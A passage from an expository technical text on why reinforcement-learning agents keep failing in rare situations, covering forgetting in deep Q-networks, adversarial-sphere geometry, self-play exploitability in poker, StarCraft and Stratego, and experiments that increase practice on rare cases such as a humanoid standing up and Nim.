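The calculation so far assumes that hazards appear at fixed rates and that the learner never forgets. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that both assumptions fail for deep Q-networks, which run Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. As in Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the agent gets less practice as it improves. A catastrophe it has learned to avoid takes up a shrinking share of its training data, even if it samples evenly from all its past experience. The network eventually forgets the danger, and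 the policy can drift back towards it. A table-based agent, by contrast, keeps its entries for states it no longer visits.

In a game called Adventure Seeker, a player moves left or right on a hill. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes too far falls off and the episode ends. A simple rule solves the game, which is to go right below a certain point and left above it. A deep Q-network quickly learned to stay safe, but as training continued it began always moving right, and fell. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network's rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level. Large penalties don't solve the problem, because they stop having any effect once the examples of failure have left the agent's memory.

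Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to provoke the failure, and their network for these two tasks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. But the same pattern appears in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, a 2018 study with a much deeper network, where the agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The study suggests forgetting as the likely cause.

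Novikov's model shows how forgetting puts a floor under the error. If each encounter teaches an untrained learner the situation with probability w, and makes a trained one forget it with probability u, the learner ends up handling it a fraction w/(w + u) of the time, however long training lasts. For a neural network, it is more realistic to let training on other states cause the forgetting. Suppose this happens with probability f per episode, and the agent meets the rare state with probability p per episode. In the long run, the chance that it can handle the state is about

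pw/(pw + f)

With w = 1/2 and f = 1 in a million, a robot that meets the wrap once in 100,000 episodes can handle it 83 per cent of the time. If a better route makes encounters ten times rarer, this drops to 33 per cent. Yet failures caused by the wrap fall from 1.7 to 0.7 per million episodes, so the average improves even though the robot gets worse at handling the wrap.

New failures limit this feedback. A robot that forgets the danger and drifts back towards it will fail more often, and those failures provide new training data. This can keep the failure rate low, though accidents will recur. It doesn't work for a state that the robot's own policy never reaches.

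### What generalisation can fix

Hutter's learner learns each situation separately, and so does Novikov's, as he acknowledges. Neural networks can apply what they learn in one situation to others, which is the strongest argument that training can close the gap. A robot's sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly, so a robot that only memorised would almost always fail. A network that has learned to back away from loose material on the floor may handle a type of wrap it has never seen.

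In one artificial task, a network generalised well enough to eliminate every error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*), trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. The spheres have 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. One network used squared values of its inputs, which suits the task, and its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if all 500 lie within a known range. After training on 50 million random points, they all did, so the network correctly classified every point on both spheres, including those it had never seen. When trained on only a million distinct points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but more than 300 coefficients were outside that range and errors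 still existed.

Generalisation can still leave a long tail of failures. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses data built by combining rules, some common and some rare. A learner can handle a new combination if it has learned the rules involved, but any rule rarer than a threshold proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, stays unlearned. If the rules follow a power law with exponent s and there are enough of them, the error again falls as n^(−(s − 1)/s). The chance of meeting an unlearned rule also grows with the number of rules in a situation. If the learned rules cover 99.9 per cent of all uses and a situation involves eight rules, about 0.8 per cent of situations contain an unlearned one.

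### How common states can overwrite rare ones

Visit frequency also weights each state's influence on shared parameters. The gradient of the average error, which tells the network how to change them, is

d(1) × g(1) + d(2) × g(2) + …

where d(i) is the share of visits that go to state i, and g(i) is the change that would most quickly reduce the error there. Suppose the robot spends 1 in 100,000 of its visits on wrap. It does badly there, so g has size 1, whereas in ordinary aisles only small improvements are left and g has size 0.001. After weighting, the wrap contributes 0.00001 and the aisles contribute almost 0.001. The wrap supplies 1 per cent of the total although its own gradient is 1,000 times larger. If the two pull a shared parameter in opposite directions, the aisles win.

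In practice, a network learns from small batches of data. A batch of 1,000 random visits has a 99 per cent chance of containing no wrap, so about 99 updates out of 100 are computed without one, and any of them may change parameters that the robot needs there. A network with enough capacity may be able to fit both states, but doing so would lower the average error only slightly, so training only weakly favours it.

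Gilmer and colleagues started their quadratic network at a solution with no errors and trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowered the average loss, and the network gained that confidence by distorting its decision boundary elsewhere.

### When the values themselves diverge

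Q-learning adds another difficulty because its targets include its own estimates of later states, which is called *bootstrapping*. Learning is *off-policy* if the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy generated. The textbook authors Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation the *deadly triad*, because together they can make the estimates diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning combines all three.

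Two states are enough to show the mechanism. One shared parameter, w, gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state leads to the second, the episode then ends, and all rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. An update in the first state moves its value towards γ × 2w. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.098, since raising the estimate also raises its target. After 100 such updates, w is more than 11,000 times as large as at the start. An update in the second state has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. One second-state update for every five first-state updates brings w back towards zero, but with only one for every six, w keeps growing.

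If the agent learns from complete episodes of its own, it visits both states equally often and w shrinks. The problem arises when the data contain too little of the state on which the other state's estimate depends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) describes the same risk for networks that update such estimates too rarely. The classic case is Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, in which the parameters grow without limit even though the linear approximation could represent the correct values exactly.

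Longer training makes diverging estimates worse, but divergence is avoidable in some settings. The basic bootstrapped method converges if the approximation is linear and the data come from the policy being evaluated. For off-policy data, *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names two families of corrected algorithms, gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning, as the main remedies for evaluating a fixed policy. Neural networks have weaker guarantees, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which even on-policy training diverges.

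### A small failure region can be close by

Failures that random tests almost never hit can still be easy to reach, as the spheres show. Gilmer and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then started from random points and moved along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The average distance reached 0.18 early in training and hardly changed after that.

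The explanation lies in the geometry of high dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1 per cent of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole. On a sphere with 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches to within 6 degrees of it. Most points are therefore close to the cap. A cap is also the shape that keeps errors as far away as possible on average, so spreading them out differently brings them closer. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

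z/√n

where n is now the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above which a normal distribution has a tail as large as the error rate. They use this expression as an approximation to the best achievable distance, and for n = 500 it gives the following values.

| Share of points misclassified | Approximate largest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
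| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The 60 trained networks, which used three different architectures, came close to this limit whenever the error rate was large enough to measure. A random disturbance of length 0.18 would almost always miss the errors, but an opponent who can choose its direction may hit one. In the warehouse robot example's terms, the average failure rate of meaning (a) depends on the volume of the failure region, while the worst case of meaning (c) depends on whether something can steer the agent into that region.

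The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that some errors exist. It doesn't imply that errors are unavoidable. The quadratic network had none, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a classifier for a similar two-sphere task that withstands small changes to the input. The number of dimensions matters too. With fewer than 100, the search by Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in the fully trained ordinary network, though some may have existed.

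Real data may be arranged differently. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone does not force errors to be that close, so better training could move them further away without making them rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

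Control problems raise further objections. A robot's joints and policy restrict the states it enters, and those states may vary in only a few independent directions. Straight-line distance may also be the wrong measure, because a failing state matters only if some sequence of actions or disturbances leads to it. A state that differs slightly in the speed of one joint may be physically out of reach, while a parked forklift can send the robot into a very different state within a minute. A misclassified point counts as an error immediately, but one poor action is often harmless because the agent can correct it at the next step. In a game, however, an opponent has many moves in which to steer towards a weakness, so the weakness need not be close to the starting position.

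## What self-play guarantees, and games where the gap was closed

An agent that trains by self-play meets only the opponents produced by its own training. If none of them steers the game towards a weakness, the agent gets no practice there. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory has procedures that avoid this problem. Researchers used one to close the gap almost completely in one form of poker, against every possible opponent.

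### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always picks rock loses every game to an opponent who always picks paper. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, does better, but the same opponent still wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Only picking each option with probability 1/3 prevents any opponent from gaining on average. When both players do this, neither can improve by changing policy alone, which is called a *Nash equilibrium*. The average result at equilibrium is the value of the game, here 0, so the three policies have exploitabilities of 1, 0.25 and 0.

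Suppose an agent learns only to beat its latest copy. It starts with rock, learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a chart of the results would look like steady progress, but every version still has an exploitability of 1. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give this as the main weakness of plain self-play, which learns fast but may repeat such cycles indefinitely.

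### Procedures that converge

In each round of *fictitious play*, both players choose the best response to the average of all the opponent's past choices, rather than to the opponent's latest copy. In one run of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock in the first nine rounds. Each has then played rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times. An opponent who always plays paper would gain only (4 − 3)/9, or about 0.11 per game, against that average, but would win every game against the latest choice, rock.

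The averages converge to equilibrium in every finite game of this kind, but possibly very slowly. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025), the classical analysis bounds the remaining gap after t rounds by a multiple of t^(−1/(m + n − 2)), where m and n are the numbers of actions open to the two players. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of 1/√t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that this rate holds for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. But *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the conjecture when an adversary settles ties between equally good responses, and Wang refuted it without relying on ties. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to build games in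 which the gap shrinks only at a rate of t^(−1/k), for any whole number k from 2 upwards. For k = 10, the game has 116 actions per player, and cutting the gap tenfold takes 10 billion times as many rounds.

*Regret minimisation* has a better guarantee. A player's regret is how much more the best single action would have earned over all rounds so far than the player did earn. Regret matching, a simple method, picks each action with a probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned, ignoring actions that would have earned less. Someone who loses the first round with rock against paper would have scored 2 more with scissors and 1 more with paper, so they next play scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. Such methods often keep total regret after T rounds below k√T for some constant k, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering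 the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The average regret per round is then at most k/√T.

When two such players meet, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so the actual results cancel when the two regrets are added:

average regret of A + average regret of B = exploitability of A's average policy + exploitability of B's average policy

The right-hand side is therefore at most 2k/√T, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts this bound tenfold. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies played, but ordinary self-play doesn't keep that average.

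A game such as poker has too many complete policies to track a regret for each. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, instead keeps separate regrets for each *information set*, a group of situations that the player can't tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards. It weights each information set by how often chance and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player always tried to reach it. A player who avoids a situation therefore keeps learning how to handle it, unlike the agent in Kakade and Langford's two-state example. But CFR needs a table with an entry for every information set and a way to visit them all.

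The *double oracle* method starts with a few policies per player, finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies, adds each player's best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if only rock is available, the equilibrium is rock and the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper and the best response is scissors. With all three, no response improves on the equilibrium, so the procedure stops. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) extended this to large games with *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which uses deep reinforcement learning to find the responses. Training only against the latest policy is a special case of PSRO in which that policy gets all the weight.

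PSRO needs a stored population of policies, results for every pairing and a new training run for each response. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that playing the games to get those results takes the most computation. A more serious problem is that the guarantee assumes training finds good responses. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning may not find one, especially in complex tasks. If beating the current population takes a long exact sequence of moves, as in the combination lock, the learner may miss it, and the procedure may appear to have converged when it has not. The equilibrium guarantees also fail outside two-player games of pure conflict, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019).

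### A poker game that is essentially solved

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those equivalent by symmetry. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a policy for all these decision points. Their program, Cepheus, used a variant of CFR called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that the program can return to an action that looked bad as soon as it proves useful.

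Earlier versions of CFR usually sampled parts of the game in each round of training. CFR+ went through the entire game in every round, for 1,579 rounds. It therefore visited a decision that comes up once in a trillion hands as often as the first decision of every hand, so no situation was rare during training. The work ran on 200 computers for 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

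The result has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Bowling and colleagues had set a threshold of 1 thousandth, which they derived from a human lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years gets through about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even a perfect opponent would need an edge of about

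1.64 × 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

per hand to show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy isn't exact. The exploitability of Cepheus is an exact calculation over all possible opponents, which makes it much stronger evidence than any series of matches. It fell as the computation went on, so in this game more training did close the gap in the worst case, meaning (c), to within a known margin.

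Unlike the designers of most reinforcement-learning systems, Cepheus's designers knew the rules exactly, stored a separate entry for each decision, and had enough computing power to visit them all. Theory guarantees only that the average policy of CFR converges. In practice, the latest policy of CFR+ was less exploitable than the average, so Bowling and colleagues used the latest policy.

### Strong against each other, weak in the worst case

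In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points above 10¹⁶⁰. Programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested how far the resulting policies were from equilibrium in the full game.

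Their method, *local best response*, has access to the program's policy. It starts by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates these probabilities after each action. It picks the bet that would earn the most if both sides only checked or called for the rest of the hand. This assumption is crude, but the method plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed the program's true exploitability. The table gives those winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last column is the highest value over all the betting options that Lisý and Bowling tried.

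| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker may also bet the pot or everything | Highest value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes all hands | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Against a worst-case opponent, each of the first four programs would lose at least four times that much. Yet in the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three programs, which included Slumbot and Act1, finished their matches against each other less than 24 apart. Slumbot beat Act1, although Act1 was harder to exploit.

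More training would not have helped much. Lisý and Bowling note that recent competition programs had generally converged well in their simplified games, and trace most of the losses to grouping hands together. A program that treats two hands as the same can't learn to play them differently, however long it trains.

The last row shows that a program can be exploitable even when an attack on it fails. That program's exploitability is 90 when the opponent can use only the four actions the program trained with, but local best response lost 536 per hand under the same restriction. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 per hand. The table covers programs from 2013 to 2016. A later program, Libratus, beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, but that result doesn't measure its exploitability.

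### Positions that perfect play avoids

A policy with zero exploitability can still contain mistakes. Suppose the program moves first in a game where a quiet move ends in a draw, while a sharp move leads to a position where only one continuation draws and the others lose. A policy that always makes the quiet move can't lose, even if it would choose a losing continuation after the sharp one. That mistake counts as a failure in a reachable state, meaning (b), but no opponent can exploit it. If the program accidentally makes the sharp move in 1 game out of 1,000 and then always chooses a losing continuation, its exploitability rises to 0.001.

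If the opponent can make the sharp move, however, an equilibrium policy must be able to draw the resulting position, or the opponent could beat it by playing that move deliberately. The policy doesn't have to win, even if the sharp move was a blunder that gave it the chance. It still has zero exploitability if it settles for a draw, because the opponent has gained nothing.

Self-play can leave the program unprepared for such moves. Once both copies stop making the sharp move, neither trains on the position that follows, and a neural network may forget the correct continuation or never learn it. An outside opponent can still make the move. The no-limit program that distinguished all hands had this problem with bet sizes, because its training game included only a few and its opponents could choose others.

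A game is *weakly solved* when a known policy secures the value of the game from the opening position, and *strongly solved* when a known policy does so from every legal position. Hypergammon, a small variant of backgammon, is strongly solved. Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in the weak sense. The strong sense isn't well defined for games with hidden information, because the value of a later position depends on what each player believes about the other's cards, and those beliefs depend on how they played to get there.

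This dependence complicates the obvious remedy of starting training games from positions that self-play seldom reaches. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that, with the same computing budget, altered starting positions let agents reach low exploitability in games where exploration is much harder. In games with hidden information, these starting positions can also bias the equilibrium that the agents learn, and the paper proposes a way to reduce this bias.

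### Training against a league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, which makes it impossible to traverse the full game. To train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, Vinyals and colleagues built a league of opponents that approximates fictitious play, and added agents trained to find weaknesses.

The league had three types of agent. *Main agents*, the ones meant for use, spent 35 per cent of their games in self-play and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent were against past players they could no longer beat and earlier exploiters. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. The exploiters were periodically reset to a network that imitated human players, so that they would try new strategies.

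Main agents chose past opponents with a weight such as (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time. Vinyals and colleagues explain that effective counter-strategies are rare, so an agent that trains against an even mixture of past players could ignore them. The rare hazard in the warehouse poses the same problem, and the weighting addresses it by making the agent face these counter-strategies more often while it still handles them badly.

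Twelve AlphaStar agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. The main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against test opponents not used in training. The equilibrium among all players in the league put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests that the agents weren't just cycling through the same strategies. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play produced a strong agent that was more likely to lose to its own past versions. But AlphaStar's human opponents didn't know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how vulnerable it would be to repeated attempts to exploit it.

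Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why populations help. They picture a game's policies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles. Cycles are most common among mediocre policies and become scarce at high skill. If a population is big enough to cover the styles of play at its own level, only a better policy can beat it, so the population keeps improving. It needs fewer members at high skill, where there are fewer cycles.

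"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the cycles at intermediate skill levels can be enormous. In Go, each player can fill half of the board with stones in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits, enough to identify its policy. Both players can then look up the winner in an agreed table, and the loser resigns. A suitable table creates a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, each of which beats the next. No population could cover that cycle, but its policies are weak and nobody would play them seriously.

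"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested its hypothesis of a narrow top on about 1,000 sampled policies per game. Training cycled when the population was small, but above a critical size it reached the strongest policies in almost every game that people play. In the artificial Disc game, it kept cycling at any population size. Most of the sampled policies came from standard search programs with different settings, so few were designed to beat one particular strong player. Attacks on superhuman Go programs show that such policies exist.

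### Stratego, and what recent measurements cover

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash to play the game without a league. Their method adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so that training converges to a fixed point instead of cycling endlessly. That fixed point becomes the next reference policy, and the process repeats. In one small game, the first round moved a player's probability of choosing heads only from 0.999 to 0.896, so several rounds are necessary. For games small enough to store in a table, the sequence of fixed points provably converges to equilibrium.

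DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against strong human players and at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight other programs. Perolat and colleagues conclude that it comes close to an equilibrium, but they say that computing a best response during training is intractable in Stratego, so its wins don't establish how close. The network gave every move some probability, which led to occasional blunders, and they had to correct these separately by removing the least likely moves. A former world champion also helped them find weaknesses in successive versions. The few remaining losses don't prove a flaw, since even an equilibrium policy will sometimes lose to a lucky gamble when information is hidden.

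Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program, faced a more demanding test. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match, played over three weeks, against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win and draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer did not find a weakness in those 20 games, but a program trained on millions of games against Ataraxos might.

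In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for this strategy game only against its current copy, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. An average of the network's parameters over training consistently played better than the latest version.

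Results like these have weakened the case that strong play requires the more elaborate procedures. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated exact exploitability in five games that are large by the standards of such calculations. Over 7,000 training runs, deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not outperform ordinary policy gradients. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a method more than 15 per cent less exploitable than several other policy-gradient methods in games small enough to traverse completely. For larger games, the paper compared methods by head-to-head results, as is usual.

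These comparisons show that the choice of algorithm affects exploitability, but they don't show that any of the algorithms would approach zero exploitability in a longer run. Cepheus, which used a table instead of a neural network, is still the clearest case of exploitability falling almost to zero in a game that people play competitively. In Stratego and StarCraft, where nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, an agent's exploitability could level off or even rise while its results against other players continue to improve.

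## Experiments that change how often the rare case is practised

A policy may fail in a rare state because the agent has had too little practice there, or because its learning method can't find the right behaviour however much practice it gets. Longer training alone can't easily separate these explanations, because slow learning and no learning look alike for a long time. Experimenters can separate them by keeping the task and the learning method the same and changing how often the agent encounters the rare state.

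### A humanoid that kept failing to stand up

In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained a single policy to make a simulated humanoid robot imitate 40 recorded human movements, each from start to finish. The recordings, or clips, last 3.7 minutes on average. During training, 4,096 simulated robots practise in parallel. When a robot finishes an episode, it restarts at a moment drawn from the reset distribution, which covers moments in all the clips. The program also learns a model of the robot's physics, and improves the policy on short sequences that the model predicts from states the robots have visited.

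Average performance reached its target in about three minutes on one graphics card, but the robot kept failing on a few clips. In earlier versions of the training recipe, most late failures came from one clip, in which the robot rolls on the floor and then stands up. Chen found that changing the amount of practice made a difference, while four other changes left the failures unchanged: correcting the recorded motion, running a tenth of training episodes under test conditions, limiting how far the policy drifted, and giving the physics model more data from the failure points.

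| Training | Iterations at which Chen tested the policy | Failures on the hardest clip |
|---|---|---|
| This clip only | up to 1,000 | 16 of 16 |
| This clip only | 1,250 to 3,000 | 0 of 128 |
| All 40 clips | 2,500, then 2,750, then 3,000 | 19%, then 3.9%, then 2.3% |
| All 40 clips, with 10% of resets just before the hard spot | 1,750 to 3,000 | 0 of 256 |

The policy could therefore learn the movement alongside the other 39 clips. In the ordinary mix, between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of resets went to the 10 seconds before the hard spot. The clips last about 8,800 seconds in total, so an even spread would have given those 10 seconds only 0.11 per cent. They were already getting at least five times that share, which was still too little to stop the failures.

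Failures also fell without the forced resets, from 19 to 2.3 per cent within 500 iterations. The experiment therefore shows that targeted practice works faster, but not that it is necessary, since ordinary training might eventually have removed the failures too. Even 256 independent tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

Resets are also an imperfect measure of how much a passage is practised. In one run, a hard passage received 15.6 per cent of resets but only 9.0 per cent of the imagined sequences that train the policy, mostly because robots that started there soon moved on to later parts of the clip. When a failure was new, the gap was wider. The passage received 18.2 per cent of resets but only 2.5 per cent of imagined sequences until newer data had replaced the old, after about 400 iterations.

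Chen automated the remedy by regularly testing the policy intended for deployment on the whole library, without the noise and random disturbances of training. After each test, 15 per cent of resets go to the places where the policy failed and the seconds before them. Failures recorded during training are a worse guide to which passages need practice. A passage that is hard only because of the added disturbances can keep receiving resets indefinitely, and a passage that fails only under test conditions gets no extra practice.

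In an earlier version of the recipe, this reallocation cut late failures from 55 to 14 over three runs, meeting a criterion Chen had set beforehand. In the final version they fell from 18 to 9, but the individual runs overlapped (10, 0 and 8 failures without reallocation, and 1, 8 and 0 with it), and Chen accepts that three runs can't establish the effect. One of the final runs also relapsed after meeting the target, failing all four tests of another clip, which involves falling and getting up, at iteration 3,100. Chen, the paper's only author, used one simulated robot and reports no tests on a real one. Each training condition in the table above rests on a single run.

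### Two earlier experiments on frequency

In 2022, for *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and colleagues had already built three test environments in which a few situations occur often and most occur rarely, following a power law. Standard agents learned the common situations but did not learn the rare ones adequately. Changes to the agent's memory, its objective and the additional prediction tasks it trained on all affected how well it learned from rare experience. Designers can therefore help an agent either by giving it more encounters with rare situations, as Chen did, or by making it learn more from each one.

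In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to run and jump well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. As the share of these levels rose, agents missed the coin less often.

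If the coin is in the same place in every training level, running to the right and running to the coin always earn the same reward, so longer training gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin. If the coin is elsewhere in 1 level out of 50, an agent that ignores it loses at most 2 per cent of its reward, and this small loss is the only training signal that favours the coin. The humanoid's problem was different because every failed attempt to stand up already counted against the policy.

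### Practice that starts too far from the solution

More encounters with a hard situation help only if the agent sometimes does the right thing there. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a drone measuring 38 by 10 centimetres to fly through a gap of 60 by 20 centimetres, which leaves 5 centimetres on either side of the drone's short dimension. When the gap is tilted, the drone has to roll to the same angle at exactly the right moment.

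In simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off at a success rate of about 70 per cent within a billion samples. Wu and colleagues then used a planning program to compute flight paths through the gap, and started training episodes from points along those paths. The success rate rose to about 96 per cent with the same number of samples, and reached 70 per cent with about a third of the data. The success rates are averages over three runs.

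On a course with three gaps close together, the agent trained without episodes that started from states along a successful path never found a way through the second gap. It had to slow down before a gap, but the reward favoured immediate forward progress, so it learned to fly fast and failed later. When episodes did start from those states, the agent experienced the results of slowing down and learned to do it. The difficulty resembles that of the combination lock. The experiment used gaps of only one size, so it does not measure how the difficulty grows as a gap narrows.

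A drone doesn't need to practise every variation separately. Wu and colleagues' policy flew through gaps that a person was moving by hand, although it had trained only on stationary ones. In simulation, it could handle faster-moving gaps if its training had included random disturbances that varied the drone's own motion.

### Nim, where practice was not enough

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) described a paper in the journal *Machine Learning* about the difficulty that self-play programs have with Nim. The description fits Zhou and Riis's *Impartial Games* (2022). An impartial game is one in which both players have the same moves available in any position.

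A short calculation gives perfect play. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. Take a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The winning strategy is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. The opponent's next move must change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can then always make all the columns even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

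Here the columns for eights, twos and ones each have an odd number of 1s. Changing those three digits in the heap of 9 turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the only winning move is to take 7 counters from that heap. If the player takes 8 instead, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1. The opponent can then remove the whole heap of 3, which leaves two matching pairs, and win by copying each of the player's moves in the matching heap.

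A player needs to know whether the count in each column is odd or even, which is called its *parity*. Zhou and Riis trained programs in the style of AlphaZero. In these programs, one part of a neural network suggests moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search examines possible continuations. From the opening position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 per cent. In the position above, it gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking 8, which loses. A search of more than 4 million simulations tried the winning move about nine times.

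The opening position occurs in every game, but a particular later position may be rare. A program can therefore play the opening correctly without having closed the gap under meaning (b).

Performance declined quickly as the number of heaps grew. After 500 rounds of training, the network correctly classified about 90 per cent of five-heap positions as won or lost, but just over 60 per cent of six-heap positions. With seven heaps, the figure stayed close to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its earlier versions rose until about round 420.

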